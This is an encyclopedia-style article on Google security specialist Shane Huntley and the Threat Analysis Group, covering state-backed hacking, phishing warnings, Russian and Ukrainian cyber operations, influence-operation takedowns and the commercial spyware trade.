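# Shane Huntley and Google's Threat Analysis Group

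## From Australian intelligence to Google's Threat Analysis Group, 2010 to 2019

Shane Huntley is a computer security specialist at Google and a co-founder of its Threat Analysis Group (TAG), the team that detects and disrupts government-backed and other serious attacks on Google and its users. Most people who have heard from TAG did so through a Gmail warning that government-backed attackers may be trying to get into their account.

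Huntley's title has changed several times. Reuters (2014) quoted Huntley as a security software engineer. *Shane Huntley on Countering Digital Threats at Google* (Patja, Polyakova and colleagues, 2020), a podcast episode from August 2020, introduced Huntley as the director of TAG. Google's undated author page, *Shane Huntley*, gives the title "Senior Director" of TAG. The page dates from 2023 or later, because its featured story marks one year since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In 2026 CYBERSEC, a security conference in Taiwan, listed Huntley as chief technology officer and senior director of Google's threat intelligence organisation. That organisation, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), combines TAG with the intelligence analysts of Mandiant, an incident-response company that Google bought in 2022.

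Little is public about Huntley's career before Google. His biography for CYBERSEC's 2023 conference lists his previous post as Technical Director, Network Exploitation Technology, in the Australian government. *Shane Huntley*, a speaker page for the hacking conference OffensiveCon, places the job in the Australian intelligence community. Intelligence agencies use "network exploitation" to mean breaking into other people's networks to collect information, so Huntley probably learned security from the attacker's side. Neither biography names an agency, gives dates or describes the work.

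### Operation Aurora and the founding of TAG

Google built the Threat Analysis Group after detecting an attack on its corporate network in mid-December 2009. It disclosed the attack on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China*. The intruders operated from China and stole intellectual property. At least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals, had faced similar attacks. According to Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking, the security company McAfee named the attack Operation Aurora because the attackers had run their malware from a folder named Aurora.

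Google later gave its own account of the attack in a documentary series, which Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022) summarised. One employee received a message with a link to a website that installed malware, which gave the attackers a foothold on a Google server. The attackers changed tactics faster than the local security team could follow. Google finally got rid of them by removing every employee from the network and resetting all passwords.

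Google believed that a primary goal of the attackers was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They reached two accounts but saw only details such as subject lines and the date an account was created, not the text of messages. While investigating, Google also found that outsiders had routinely been getting into the accounts of dozens of people in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China. These outsiders had not breached Google, so better-defended servers would not have stopped them. They had most likely used phishing, which means tricking a person into giving up a password or opening a malicious file or link, or had put malware on the users' computers.

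The best evidence for TAG's founding date is the speaker biography for Marquis-Boire and Huntley's 2014 conference talk, *Tomorrow's News is Today's Intel*. It says Huntley joined Google in May 2010, four months after the Aurora disclosure, "to help form" TAG within the security team. The other founder on record is Mike Wiacek, who, according to Dark Reading's *Mike Wiacek*, founded and managed TAG and was instrumental in identifying Aurora as an attack by a state. The two accounts are compatible if Wiacek started and ran the group and Huntley was among its first members. CYBERSEC's 2026 biography says Huntley has been "leading teams" for 16 years, which is hard to reconcile with his role in 2014, when he was an engineer whose listed duties were malware analysis and new ways to detect threats.

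TAG was one part of a larger rebuilding after Aurora. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, said in a speech that the attack also led the company to create Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown software flaws, and to redesign its network so that an intruder who gets past the outer defenses no longer has wide access inside. Walker ranked the redesign above sharing intelligence, arguing that companies can put too much weight on information sharing and that secure products matter more.

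### How TAG works

TAG's main opponents are government-backed hackers, who break into accounts or systems for a state as its employees or contractors. Their usual method is phishing. More demanding attacks need an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. Some governments buy these capabilities from commercial spyware vendors, which sell them tools to break into and monitor phones or computers. TAG also works against coordinated influence operations, which use accounts with hidden or false ownership to sway opinion and may not involve a break-in.

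The team's advantage is the amount of traffic Google handles. In early 2019 Gmail had more than 1.5 billion active users, Chrome had more than a billion, and people used more than two billion Android phones, according to figures from the technology site Motherboard reprinted in Packet Storm's *How Google Tracks Hackers*. Phishing emails sent to Gmail addresses pass through Google's filters, and Google checks the apps in its Play Store. Its Safe Browsing service identifies dangerous websites, including those linked from phishing emails, and warns people who are about to open one. Google also owns VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, so TAG can study malware from attacks that didn't involve a Google product. Android Authority reported that the team feeds the malware it finds into a private copy of Google Search, which it can query much as other people query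 the web.

Analysts then look for features that separate attacks share, such as code, a server or a delivery method. If enough features overlap, they treat the attacks as the work of one actor. Huntley (2019), in *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation*, gave the example of Sandworm, a Russia-linked group. In December 2017 TAG found that Sandworm was adding malware to legitimate Android apps and uploading the altered versions to the Play Store for users in South Korea. Sandworm altered eight apps in this way, and each had fewer than ten installs. TAG also identified a campaign from that September with similar tactics, which used a fake version of a Ukrainian email app. The fake version was installed about 1,000 times. TAG and the Play Protect team, which screens Android apps, wrote detections for the whole malware family.

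In November 2018 Sandworm changed its approach and sent phishing emails to app developers in Ukraine. It compromised at least one, who had several apps in the store, including one with more than 200,000 installs. The hackers built a backdoor into a legitimate app, signed the package with the developer's own key, so that a signature check alone would not have stopped it, and uploaded it. Play Protect caught the app at upload, and no user was infected.

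In the same post, Huntley wrote that TAG tracked more than 270 groups from more than 50 countries. Google gave the same figure in 2021, and a CYBERSEC biography still gave "over 270" in 2023. Since the figure didn't change in four years, it is better read as a rough estimate than as an exact count. Huntley described the groups as "targeted or government-backed" in 2019, while the 2023 biography mentioned only government-backed groups.

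Analysts can group attacks together without knowing who ordered them. Judging who is behind an attack, with a stated level of confidence, is called attribution, and the clues can mislead. *Peering into the Aquarium* (Mehta, Leonard and Huntley, 2014), an internal Google paper, examined 113 samples of a hacking tool called X-Agent for language settings. Of these, 68 contained the kind of data that records such a setting, and the most common value was Russian. The paper noted that malware authors can fake the setting, though they often forget to. It also found that the hackers behind X-Agent put their own payloads into exploits that Chinese attackers had often used first, so an analyst who relied on the exploit alone could have blamed the wrong country.

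Confidence in an attribution can also take years to build. In January 2010 Google wrote only that Aurora originated from China. A day later Villeneuve (2010), in *Google's New Approach*, published by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the attribution to the Chinese government unclear. By 2022 Walker described Aurora as an attack "attributed to the Chinese government". In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. According to Google's own documentary, in which Huntley describes the search, TAG ran the malware through its private search engine, found related behaviour and accounts, and concluded that North Korea was responsible.

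When TAG finds malicious web addresses, Google adds them to Safe Browsing, which warns anyone whose browser uses the service. If attackers are exploiting a zero-day, TAG tells the software's maker and allows seven days for a fix or a public advisory, after which it releases an advisory itself. According to Google's *Identifying vulnerabilities and protecting you from phishing* (2020), the team found zero-days in Android, Chrome, iOS, Internet Explorer and Windows in 2019. TAG also shares information with law enforcement and other technology companies, and since 2020 it has published a quarterly bulletin of its actions.

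### Warning the targets

Google has warned the targets of government-backed phishing since 2012. Huntley said at a 2022 press briefing that it does so because people have a right to know and because they make good decisions once they understand the threat (Manila Bulletin, *Google Threat Analysis Group on protecting users and customers against cyberattacks*, 2022). From July to September 2019, the company sent more than 12,000 warnings to users in 149 countries. Over 90 percent of those users had received emails that tried to capture a password or other login details. The number of warnings was within ten percent of the totals for the same months of 2017 and 2018.

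Huntley (2018) explained in *A reminder about government-backed phishing* that Google sends the warnings in batches, rather than at the moment of detection, so that attackers cannot work out its defences. An attacker who learned that a target had received an alert minutes after a certain email arrived would know which email Google had caught, and could change the wording or the link until the alerts stopped. A batch that covers weeks of attacks by several groups reveals much less.

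The October 2021 batch of warnings was unusually large. In late September, TAG detected a phishing campaign by APT28, also known as Fancy Bear, which the FBI and the NSA have linked to Russian military intelligence. The campaign targeted about 14,000 Gmail users in many industries. Google sent the warnings on 6 October, and recipients began posting them on social media. Huntley told The Record that the campaign accounted for 86 percent of that month's batch (*Google notifies 14,000 Gmail users of targeted APT28 attacks*, 2021). That implies a total of roughly 16,300 warnings, with about 2,300 for all the other groups TAG was following combined.

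The same campaign inflated the year's warning count. Google's *Countering threats from Iran* (2021) put the warnings so far in 2021 at more than 50,000, nearly 33 percent above the same point in 2020, which implies about 37,600 a year earlier. Without APT28's 14,000, the 2021 figure would have been around 36,000, and there would have been no increase. The number of warnings measures how many people attackers tried to reach, but it is a poor guide to how many attacks worked or how much damage they did.

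Huntley spent much of that week explaining this. In a Twitter thread quoted by Security Affairs (2021), he wrote that a warning means "targeting NOT compromise" and that its main use is to tell people they may be a target next time. He said activists, journalists and officials should not be surprised to get one. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian military-linked hackers target 14,000 Gmail users in phishing campaign*, a Google spokesman said that the company had marked all of the campaign's emails to Gmail users as spam and blocked them. Only Google can check that claim. Batching also delays warnings, and the targets of the September emails heard about them a week or so later. The delay matters little if Google has already blocked the emails, but it could matter a good deal for a target whom an attack did reach.

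### The 2014 research on journalists and on Russian malware

Huntley's first widely reported findings came in March 2014, when he spoke at the Black Hat Asia conference in Singapore with Morgan Marquis-Boire, a Google engineer who also worked with Citizen Lab. State-sponsored hackers had attacked 21 of the world's top 25 news organisations, according to The Register's *Google researcher says government hack attacks on journos on the rise* (2014). Huntley told Reuters that journalists were "massively over-represented" among the targets.

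The slides by Huntley and Marquis-Boire describe several attacks on news organisations. Staff at one large media company received a fake questionnaire that appeared to come from a Beijing news office, and ten of them opened it, trusting their antivirus software. Intruders at a national newspaper used a European vendor's commercial tools, of a kind sold only to governments. On 20 December 2013 an attacker tried three times in two hours to infect the computers of two employees of ESAT, an Ethiopian broadcaster. Much of this did not require great skill. The slides list phishing under the heading "The scariest lame threat" and show attackers relying on old exploits for as long as they worked.

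The figure of 21 out of 25 counts organisations that hackers tried to get into, and Huntley did not disclose how many attempts succeeded. The 25 sites were ranked by web traffic, and only nine of them used Google to host their email, according to the security researcher Ashkan Soltani. For at least twelve of the 21, the evidence must have come from somewhere other than company mail on Google's servers, perhaps from reporters' personal accounts or from VirusTotal. Both researchers declined to explain how Google monitors such attacks. Disclosures by victims support the general finding. *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Bloomberg and *The Washington Post* had all disclosed state-sponsored attacks during 2013, and *Security by Obscurity*, a scholarly article on how journalists think about security, treats the 2014 talk as corroboration of that pattern.

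*Peering into the Aquarium*, which Google did not intend for the public, followed on 5 September 2014. Huntley and two colleagues, Neel Mehta and Billy Leonard, circulated it among security specialists to improve antivirus detection, which was catching only about a third of the samples. The paper covers two tools that the group now known as APT28 used together. The hackers spread the first, Sofacy, fairly widely to see whose computers they could get into. They kept the second, X-Agent, for the most important victims, which lowered the risk of discovery. X-Agent could use USB sticks to reach computers with no internet connection.

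Mehta and colleagues used that division of labour to estimate whom the hackers cared about, by comparing where people had uploaded each tool to VirusTotal. Georgia accounted for 3.5 percent of the Sofacy uploads but 28.9 percent of the X-Agent uploads, from which they inferred that the country had at one point been a high-priority target. They added that the measure lags because a victim has to find the malware before anyone can upload it, which can take years.

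Motherboard obtained the paper from two sources and published it about two and a half years later, in *A glimpse into how much Google knows about Russian government hackers*. The text refers only to a "sophisticated state-sponsored group", but the title mentions "the Aquarium", a nickname for the headquarters of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Matt Suiche, a security researcher who reviewed the paper for Motherboard, concluded that Google had attributed the tools to Russia before any security company publicly did. The lead was short, as the American company FireEye published its report on APT28 in October 2014, a month after the date on Google's paper. According to Motherboard, several companies were already exchanging information about the group.

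### Speaking to the public, 2018 and 2019

By 2018 Huntley was also writing for ordinary Gmail users. His August post on phishing appeared eleven weeks before the American midterm elections, while government-backed phishing was in the news. He wrote that only a small minority of users would ever face such attackers, but that they lived all over the world and the attempts came from dozens of countries. He advised users to act on a warning at once and turn on two-step verification. For people at particular risk, he recommended the Advanced Protection Program, which protects accounts with physical security keys.

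On Motherboard's podcast in February 2019, Huntley said core Google had gone a long time without a really big incident, but he still worried about "some actor that's going to come for us that I don't know about", as quoted by Packet Storm. In January 2021 Google exposed an operation by a more familiar adversary, North Korea, in which hackers posed as security researchers, won the trust of real ones and sent them to a website loaded with exploits. The operation had compromised two of Google's computers, according to Android Authority.

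## Elections, influence operations and the war in Ukraine, 2020 to 2024

On 4 June 2020 Huntley announced on Twitter that a Chinese government-backed group had sent phishing emails to staff on Joe Biden's presidential campaign, and that an Iranian government-backed group had done the same to Donald Trump's. In the same tweet, which IOL (2020) reprinted, he wrote that there was "No sign of compromise", that Google had sent the targets its government-attack warning, and that it had referred the matter to federal law enforcement. Over the next few years he became the person reporters quoted when Google commented on state hacking, and he signed many of TAG's regular publications.

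In a follow-up tweet, reported by Security Magazine, Huntley named the groups as China's APT31 and Iran's APT35. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that pursues its targets over a long period.) The Los Angeles Times, in *Hackers backed by foreign countries targeted Trump and Biden campaigns, Google says* (2020), got the pairing backwards, so Huntley's tweet is the safer source. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Times (2020) that the hackers had targeted the staff's personal email. Those accounts are sensible targets because a campaign's security team doesn't manage them.

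The Iranian effort was more successful four years later. According to Fortune (2024), Google reported in August 2024 that an Iranian group had got into the personal Gmail account of a high-profile political consultant, and that Google had told the FBI in July. Google also said that the group had phished both the Biden and the Trump campaigns in the 2020 cycle, from as early as June. This is probably the group in Huntley's tweet, which would mean the tweet described only part of its activity.

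### North Korea's approach to security researchers

The North Korean operation that reached two of Google's own computers targeted security researchers. They are valuable targets because they may have details of software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. TAG's Adam Weidemann, rather than Huntley, signed the post that exposed the operation on 25 January 2021, *New campaign targeting security researchers*. According to Weidemann (2021), the hackers first built a reputation by running a blog that analysed known flaws and promoting it through a set of Twitter accounts. The blog included guest posts by real researchers who did not know who ran it.

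The hackers faked some of their work. On 14 January they shared a video of what they said was a working exploit for a recently patched flaw in Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Several YouTube commenters noticed that the exploit didn't work. The hackers then used a second Twitter account to insist that the video was "not a fake video."

Once the hackers had a researcher's attention, they proposed working together and sent a project for Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool. It contained source code for an exploit, as a collaborator would expect, and a malware file that ran when the researcher built the project. Other victims only followed a Twitter link to the blog. Their computers had fully updated versions of Windows 10 and Chrome, but a backdoor was running on them shortly afterwards. Weidemann could not say how the hackers had done this and asked readers for help.

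Weidemann's post gave researchers a list of accounts and web domains to check their own machines against. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) described the 2021 attacks as using zero-days, which would explain why the updates gave no protection. It also reported a new campaign against researchers, probably by the same hackers, using at least one zero-day that the software's maker had not yet patched.

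### The war in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In March TAG reported that it had sent hundreds of government-attack warnings to Ukrainian users over the previous twelve months, and that most of the hacking came from Russia. Google's *An update on the threat landscape* described three groups active in the first weeks of the war. APT28 was phishing users of ukr.net, a popular Ukrainian email provider. Ghostwriter, a Belarusian group, was trying to steal the passwords of Polish and Ukrainian officials and soldiers. Mustang Panda, a Chinese group, sent European organisations malware disguised as a file about the situation at the EU's borders with Ukraine. Google was also protecting more than 150 Ukrainian websites from attacks that flood a site with traffic to knock it offline.

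In February 2023, Google published a fuller account, *Fog of War*, a joint report by TAG, Mandiant and Google's Trust & Safety team, which enforces the company's rules on content. The report dates the start of the Russian cyber campaign to well before the invasion. On 6 April 2021, a few weeks after Russia began massing troops on the border, a group that Google calls FROZENVISTA started sending phishing emails to at least 1,966 people in Ukraine. More than 80 percent of them worked for the government or the military, and the other targets included water suppliers and one of the country's largest oil and gas companies.

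The report's most quoted figures are that Russian phishing rose 250 percent against users in Ukraine and more than 300 percent against users in NATO countries in 2022, compared with 2020. CyberScoop's *Hacks, leaks and wipers* said the NATO increase happened "over the last year", which makes it look faster than it was. A 250 percent increase means phishing reached three and a half times its 2020 level, but Google charted monthly counts only for 2021 and 2022, so readers can't tell whether the 2020 number was large or small.

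Google presented the NATO figure as Russian phishing, but the report says elsewhere that the Belarusian group behind the Ghostwriter campaigns drove most of the 2022 increase, with a focus on Poland and Lithuania. Google considers the group closely aligned with Russia. A chart in the same report seems to contradict this account, attributing 77.5 percent of the targets in NATO countries to APT28 and only 15.5 percent to the Belarusian group. This is probably because the chart also covers 2021, when APT28 sent a wave of phishing emails to 14,000 people.

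Several of the phishing campaigns tracked events in the war. Sandworm targeted a Turkish company whose drones Ukraine was using in the first weeks of the war. The Russian group COLDRIVER built fake login pages for three American nuclear research laboratories and emailed their scientists in August and September 2022, around the time UN inspectors travelled to the Russian-held nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia. COLDRIVER also broke into the email accounts of prominent British supporters of Brexit, and a website published the messages as evidence of a secret plot. Google had not seen the group leak stolen material before.

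Attacks meant to destroy data peaked around the invasion. Mandiant observed more of them in Ukraine in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years. It found at least six different wipers, programs that erase a computer's data. The attackers often relied on access they had gained months earlier, which they lost when victims cleaned up their networks. After the first wave, the attacks came more slowly and looked less coordinated. According to the report, they were probably less damaging than earlier Russian attacks on Ukraine, and little of the damage spread abroad. The main exception was an attack on the satellite company Viasat hours before the invasion, which cut off tens of thousands of internet customers across Europe and disrupted the connections of 5,800 wind turbines.

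On 16 March 2022 hackers put a false announcement of Ukraine's surrender on the website and live news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, while a deepfake video showed President Zelensky delivering the same text. That day Mandiant found a wiper on the network of a Ukrainian organisation, set to run about three hours before Zelensky was due to address the US Congress.

Huntley told CyberScoop that there was a constant barrage of attacks, "but that doesn't mean there is a significant success". The evidence supports his caution, because the phishing figures, like TAG's counts of warnings, measure attempts rather than successes. He also said it was unclear how closely Russia's hackers worked with its army: "Is it really well coordinated, or are they mostly operating independently?"

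### Influence operations and the TAG Bulletin

*Fog of War* also covered Russian propaganda, which TAG had been reporting on in its quarterly TAG Bulletin. In an August 2020 episode of their podcast, Patja and colleagues asked Huntley about the Bulletin for the first quarter of that year. By the time the episode came out, Google had published the second-quarter Bulletin, which reported actions against campaigns from Iran, Russia and China.

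Google treats coordination and deception as the marks of an influence operation. In the Russian cases, TAG looked at clusters of accounts that opened YouTube channels, posted videos, and commented on and upvoted one another's videos, all during Russian office hours. It also looked for supposedly independent news sites with hidden ties to Russian intelligence. Openly state-run outlets such as RT don't fit this description, so Google dealt with them separately, by stopping them from earning advertising money and keeping them out of its recommendations. TAG investigates, and other Google teams use its findings to decide what to remove.

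Entries in the *TAG Bulletin* are usually two sentences long. A typical one, from July 2022, is in an issue that Huntley (2022) signed. It describes Google's closure of seven YouTube channels linked to a Russian consulting firm. The channels posted in Russian in support of Russia and against Ukraine and the United States. Entries give the number of channels, blogs, advertising accounts or web domains, the language, the political line and, if Google knows it, the country. They don't name the channels or give the evidence, so outsiders have little to check.

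The entries show Google removing campaigns on opposite sides of the same argument. The Asia Business Daily, in *Google Shuts Down 449 Korean Political YouTube Channels over 'Opinion Manipulation'* (2026), counted 367 closures of Korean political channels in May 2026, just before local elections. Going by the entries in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026), 195 of these channels belonged to campaigns that criticised the South Korean government, 151 to campaigns that supported it, and 21 to campaigns that did both.

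In 2022 Google removed 1,956 "instances" of Russian influence activity, a term that covers anything from a YouTube channel to an advertising account. This total doesn't measure influence, because a channel that nobody watched counts the same as one with a million subscribers. Two organisations accounted for 92 percent of the instances: the Internet Research Agency, the troll farm that interfered in the 2016 American election, and a consulting firm that works for the Russian government. Over 90 percent of the instances were in Russian, so the main audience was domestic. Accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency also made short videos to lift the morale of Russian soldiers in Ukraine, but the vast majority of these had no views.

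The largest case is DRAGONBRIDGE, which Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation* describes as a disinformation campaign affiliated with the Chinese state. It is almost certainly the unnamed network linked to China that appears repeatedly in the 2024 and 2026 bulletins, which posts in Chinese and English about China and American foreign policy. In early June 2024 Google announced the removal of 1,320 of the network's YouTube channels and 1,177 of its blogs, according to The Hacker News' *Google Takes Down Influence Campaigns Tied to China, Indonesia, and Russia* (2024). Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2024) records another 1,595 channels and 32 blogs for May of that year. Google removed 5,952 channels in the first quarter of 2026 and 5,090 in May 2026 alone.

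After years of removals on this scale, the network was still opening channels by the thousand. A high monthly figure could mean that the network had grown, that Google had become better at finding it, or that its operators were replacing lost channels faster. The figure doesn't measure how many people watched. The bulletins give no views or subscribers for the network, and a channel that Google closes soon after it opens has had little time to find an audience. View counts would also need careful interpretation, because accounts in a network can watch and upvote each other's videos. A list of closed channels can't show whether real people saw the videos and changed their minds.

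The Bulletin still appears in 2026, but no longer under TAG's name. Huntley was still signing it in July 2023 (Huntley, 2023). By June 2024 The Hacker News was attributing it to Billy Leonard, one of Huntley's co-authors on the 2014 malware paper. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, seems to have been the last issue with the old title. The next was Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026). Trust & Safety signed the issue after that, published on 31 July 2026, though The Asia Business Daily still credited it to TAG.

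### The dispute over a Western counterterrorism operation

The 2026 bulletins include networks linked to the United States, France, Canada and Ukraine, although a link to a country doesn't mean its government was involved. Hacking by a friendly government had already put Google in a more difficult position. In early 2021 Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, published research with TAG on an expert group that had used eleven zero-days in nine months against iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. The group infected websites and waited for its targets to visit them. In March MIT Technology Review (2021) revealed that the hackers worked for a Western government allied with the United States, and that Google had shut down their active counterterrorism operation.

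Google had not said who the hackers were, but its teams knew both the hackers and their targets, according to a passage of the article reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Google's Project Zero Finds a Nation-State Zero-Day Operation* (2021). The passage says it is unclear whether Google warned any government before it acted.

The decision divided Google's staff. Some employees argued that counterterrorism missions should be off limits for public disclosure, according to a passage from the article that the blogger Hasnain quoted in *Google's unusual move to shut down an active counterterrorism operation*. Michael Coppola, a security researcher outside the company, objected that Google had destroyed the operation "unilaterally", as quoted by Pixel Envy. The case for leaving such an operation alone is that a government that can no longer read a suspect's phone may have to send people to collect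 the information in person, or go without it.

The worry had a precedent in 2018, when the Russian security company Kaspersky exposed an American-led operation against ISIS and Al Qaeda. American officials said the exposure had lost them a valuable surveillance programme and put soldiers' lives at risk. But Sasha Romanosky, a former Pentagon official who had studied private cybersecurity investigations, told MIT Technology Review that firms typically don't attribute American operations and "politely move aside". Some firms will remove a friendly government's malware without telling the public.

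Google justified fixing the flaws on the grounds that other hackers would eventually use them, whoever was using them at the time, so fixing them was always the right choice, according to an MIT Technology Review excerpt in Daring Fireball's *Google's Project Zero Exposed Zero-Day Bugs Being Exploited by Western Counterterrorism Agencies* (2021). Pixel Envy defended Google with a similar argument, saying that the harm from exposing an operation varies from case to case, but an unreported flaw will sooner or later reach people who should never have it, as happened with WannaCry.

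Google's case for fixing the flaws is stronger than its critics' case against it. Several were in its own products, and leaving them open would have meant knowingly exposing millions of users to protect one operation whose value Google could not judge. A fix would also have broken the exploits on updated devices even if Google had published nothing. The critics have a stronger case about notice, since a warning to the government concerned might have given it time to protect its people and find another source of information. How much damage the exposure did is unknown, because neither the government nor its targets have been publicly named. The security world's satirical Pwnie Awards sided with the critics in *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Lamest Vendor Response* (2022).

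Huntley doesn't appear to have commented on the dispute in public. His Lawfare interview came out seven months before the story broke. TAG regularly names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as the sponsors of attacks, but it did not name this government.

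## The campaign against commercial spyware, 2017 to 2026

Only a few governments can run an operation like that with tools they built themselves. Many others buy the tools from private companies. Huntley testified about those companies to the House Intelligence Committee on 27 July 2022. He argued that the spyware trade did more harm than good and urged the United States to consider a complete ban on federal purchases.

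Google had been working against commercial spyware since at least 2017. Huntley (2022) recalled in *Written Testimony* that Android became the first mobile platform that year to warn users about Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group. Google found fewer than three dozen installs. In 2019 Google learned from NSO's marketing that the company seemed to have a zero-day for Android, then identified the flaw and fixed it. By 2022 TAG had a team of analysts for spyware vendors and their customers, separate from those who followed China, Russia and North Korea.

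### How the trade works

A spyware vendor starts with zero-days, which its own researchers find or it buys from freelancers and brokers. One flaw is rarely enough to take over a modern phone, because the operating system keeps apps from reading each other's data, so the vendor links several exploits into a chain. The first runs the attacker's code inside one app, and the rest break out of that app and gain full control of the phone. The chain then installs the spyware, which can copy messages and passwords, track the phone's location and record through its microphone. According to *Buying Spying*, a 2024 TAG report, the vendor also supplies a system for reading the stolen data. The government customer picks the target, sends the bait and operates the product.

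The same report describes a leaked price list from Intellexa, an alliance of vendors. For €8 million, a government could run the spyware on ten phones at a time and make up to 100 infections, or €80,000 each if it used them all. The price included a year's maintenance, so if a software maker fixed a flaw the spyware relied on, Intellexa would supply a new exploit. The base price covered only targets in the customer's own country. Adding phones from five other countries cost €1.2 million, and spyware that survived a restart cost another €3 million. Many customers skipped that last option and reinfected the phone when necessary.

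Hack-for-hire firms carry out attacks themselves. Huntley told the committee that they target a wide range of people and tend to use known security flaws. TAG had published examples from India, Russia and the United Arab Emirates the month before. Spyware vendors usually leave the hacking to their customers, so identifying the vendor doesn't reveal which government was responsible. For example, Pegasus infected the phone of Galina Timchenko, head of the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, in February 2023, and a year later the country behind the attack was still unknown.

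NSO has used this division of labour to distance itself from abuses, saying that it cannot see what its customers do. It has also said that it strictly controls how they use the product. Jewish Insider's *House hearing highlights U.S. concerns about Israeli NSO group spyware* reports that Huntley pointed out the conflict between these claims and found it "difficult to believe" that NSO had no access to its clients' data.

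The most advanced products use zero-click exploits, which attack the software that a phone uses to process some incoming messages automatically, for example to display a picture. The target doesn't have to open a link or do anything else, and may never see the message. Huntley described one that NSO had used against iPhones as "a weapon against which there is no defense". Owners could not defend their phones against it, but after researchers exposed it, Apple broke it by moving this processing into a more restricted part of the system.

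### What TAG can count

Huntley reported that commercial vendors had developed seven of the nine zero-days TAG discovered in 2021. TAG was tracking more than 30 vendors. It had high confidence that one of them, Cytrox, had packaged five flaws in Chrome and Android and sold them to at least eight governments, and that the targets included journalists and opposition politicians. *Buying Spying* attributes the sales to Intellexa, the alliance that includes Cytrox, and names the eight countries as Egypt, Armenia, Greece, Madagascar, Côte d'Ivoire, Serbia, Spain and Indonesia. Huntley also described zero-day attacks on users in Armenia, which Citizen Lab had linked to Candiru, another Israeli vendor.

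By February 2024 TAG was tracking about 40 spyware vendors and attributed to them 20 of the 25 zero-days it had found in 2023. The share was lower over the five years from 2019 to 2023, when vendors developed 33 of the 53 zero-days TAG found. Excluding 2021 and 2023, they developed only six of 19, assuming that Google counted in the same way throughout. Huntley's figure for 2021 was accurate for that year but a poor guide to the average.

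TAG can count only the flaws that someone has caught attackers using. Google calls its vendor totals a lower bound, since some exploits escape detection and others can't be traced to their developer. But state hackers' own exploits also escape detection, so vendors' true share could be higher or lower than the published one. The counts also don't measure how many people a government spied on with each flaw.

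GTIG's yearly review covers a wider range of products. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. For the first time, GTIG attributed more of them to spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. It could attribute only 42 of the 90, including 18 to vendors and 15 to state groups, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. SecurityWeek reported that three of the attributions in each of these two categories were only "likely".

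A lead of three, with 48 cases unattributed, is weak evidence that vendors have overtaken states. The counting method probably inflates that lead too. Vendors concentrate on phones, where one attack may need three or more flaws, and each flaw counts separately. Chinese espionage groups prefer routers and other network equipment, where security software often can't run and where GTIG says its count is probably too low. It is safer to conclude that vendors now account for a large part of known zero-day use. Their customers are also governments, so the comparison is largely between states that build their own tools and states that buy them.

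### Do the harms outweigh the benefits?

Huntley mainly argued that vendors were "arming nation state actors" that could not have developed such tools themselves. Scott-Railton (2022) made the same argument at the hearing on behalf of Citizen Lab, in *Written testimony of John Scott-Railton*. He described a new tier of "pay-to-play" governments that have the money but lack the trained computer scientists, and said that many of them have no clear oversight.

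Huntley added that vendors keep stockpiles of secret flaws, and that hackers had broken into several vendors over the previous ten years. Anyone could end up with a stolen stockpile. He gave North Korea's campaign against security researchers as an example of a state trying to obtain exploits in this way. More recently, GTIG's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* reports that several vendors and suspected state hackers have used the same iPhone exploit chain since at least November 2025, in separate campaigns against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine.

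The harm to individual targets is well documented. Pegasus infected the phones of 22 people at El Faro, an investigative news outlet in El Salvador, one of them for 269 days. Its director, Carlos Dada, told Google that El Faro lost all its sources the day it reported the infections. In Poland, hackers got into Senator Krzysztof Brejza's phone at least 33 times in 2019, while he was running the opposition's election campaign. Freedom House identified 48 governments that pursue their critics abroad and found that at least 19 of them use commercial spyware.

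Vendors reply that their products exist to fight crime and terrorism and that abuses are exceptions. Scott-Railton answered that abuses had followed every widely sold hacking tool for a decade, and that when Citizen Lab examined all the targets of one exploit over a set period, a substantial fraction of the cases were governments spying on each other. This is good evidence against the claim that the tools serve only police work. It doesn't show how much legitimate police work they support, and police forces rarely publish such cases.

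Huntley wrote in his testimony that the harms "outweigh any benefit to continued use", but he didn't try to estimate the benefit. His judgement is convincing for governments with weak courts and a record of spying on journalists. It is harder to defend for a police force that needs a judge's warrant for each target, a case he didn't discuss separately.

Google also has a commercial interest in the question. Vendors make money by breaking into Android, Chrome and other products, and of the 72 zero-days known to have hit Google products from mid-2014 to 2023, TAG attributed 35 to vendors. Google and its users both want such flaws fixed. But a ban would spare Google some of the cost of defending its products, while any loss to criminal investigations would fall on others. Most of the statistics come from Google too, but Citizen Lab, which says it is independent of companies and governments and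 does no commissioned research, reached much the same view of the industry from its own investigations.

Fixing software flaws does hurt the spyware vendors. After Google patched two flaws in Chrome on 14 April 2023, Intellexa needed about 45 days to deliver a replacement exploit. TAG caught the new one, which worked for less than a week. Intellexa could still afford to start again, and Huntley told the committee that the answer had to include changing the industry's incentives. One of his aims was to make engineers "think twice" before taking a job at a company like NSO.

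### What happened to the recommendations

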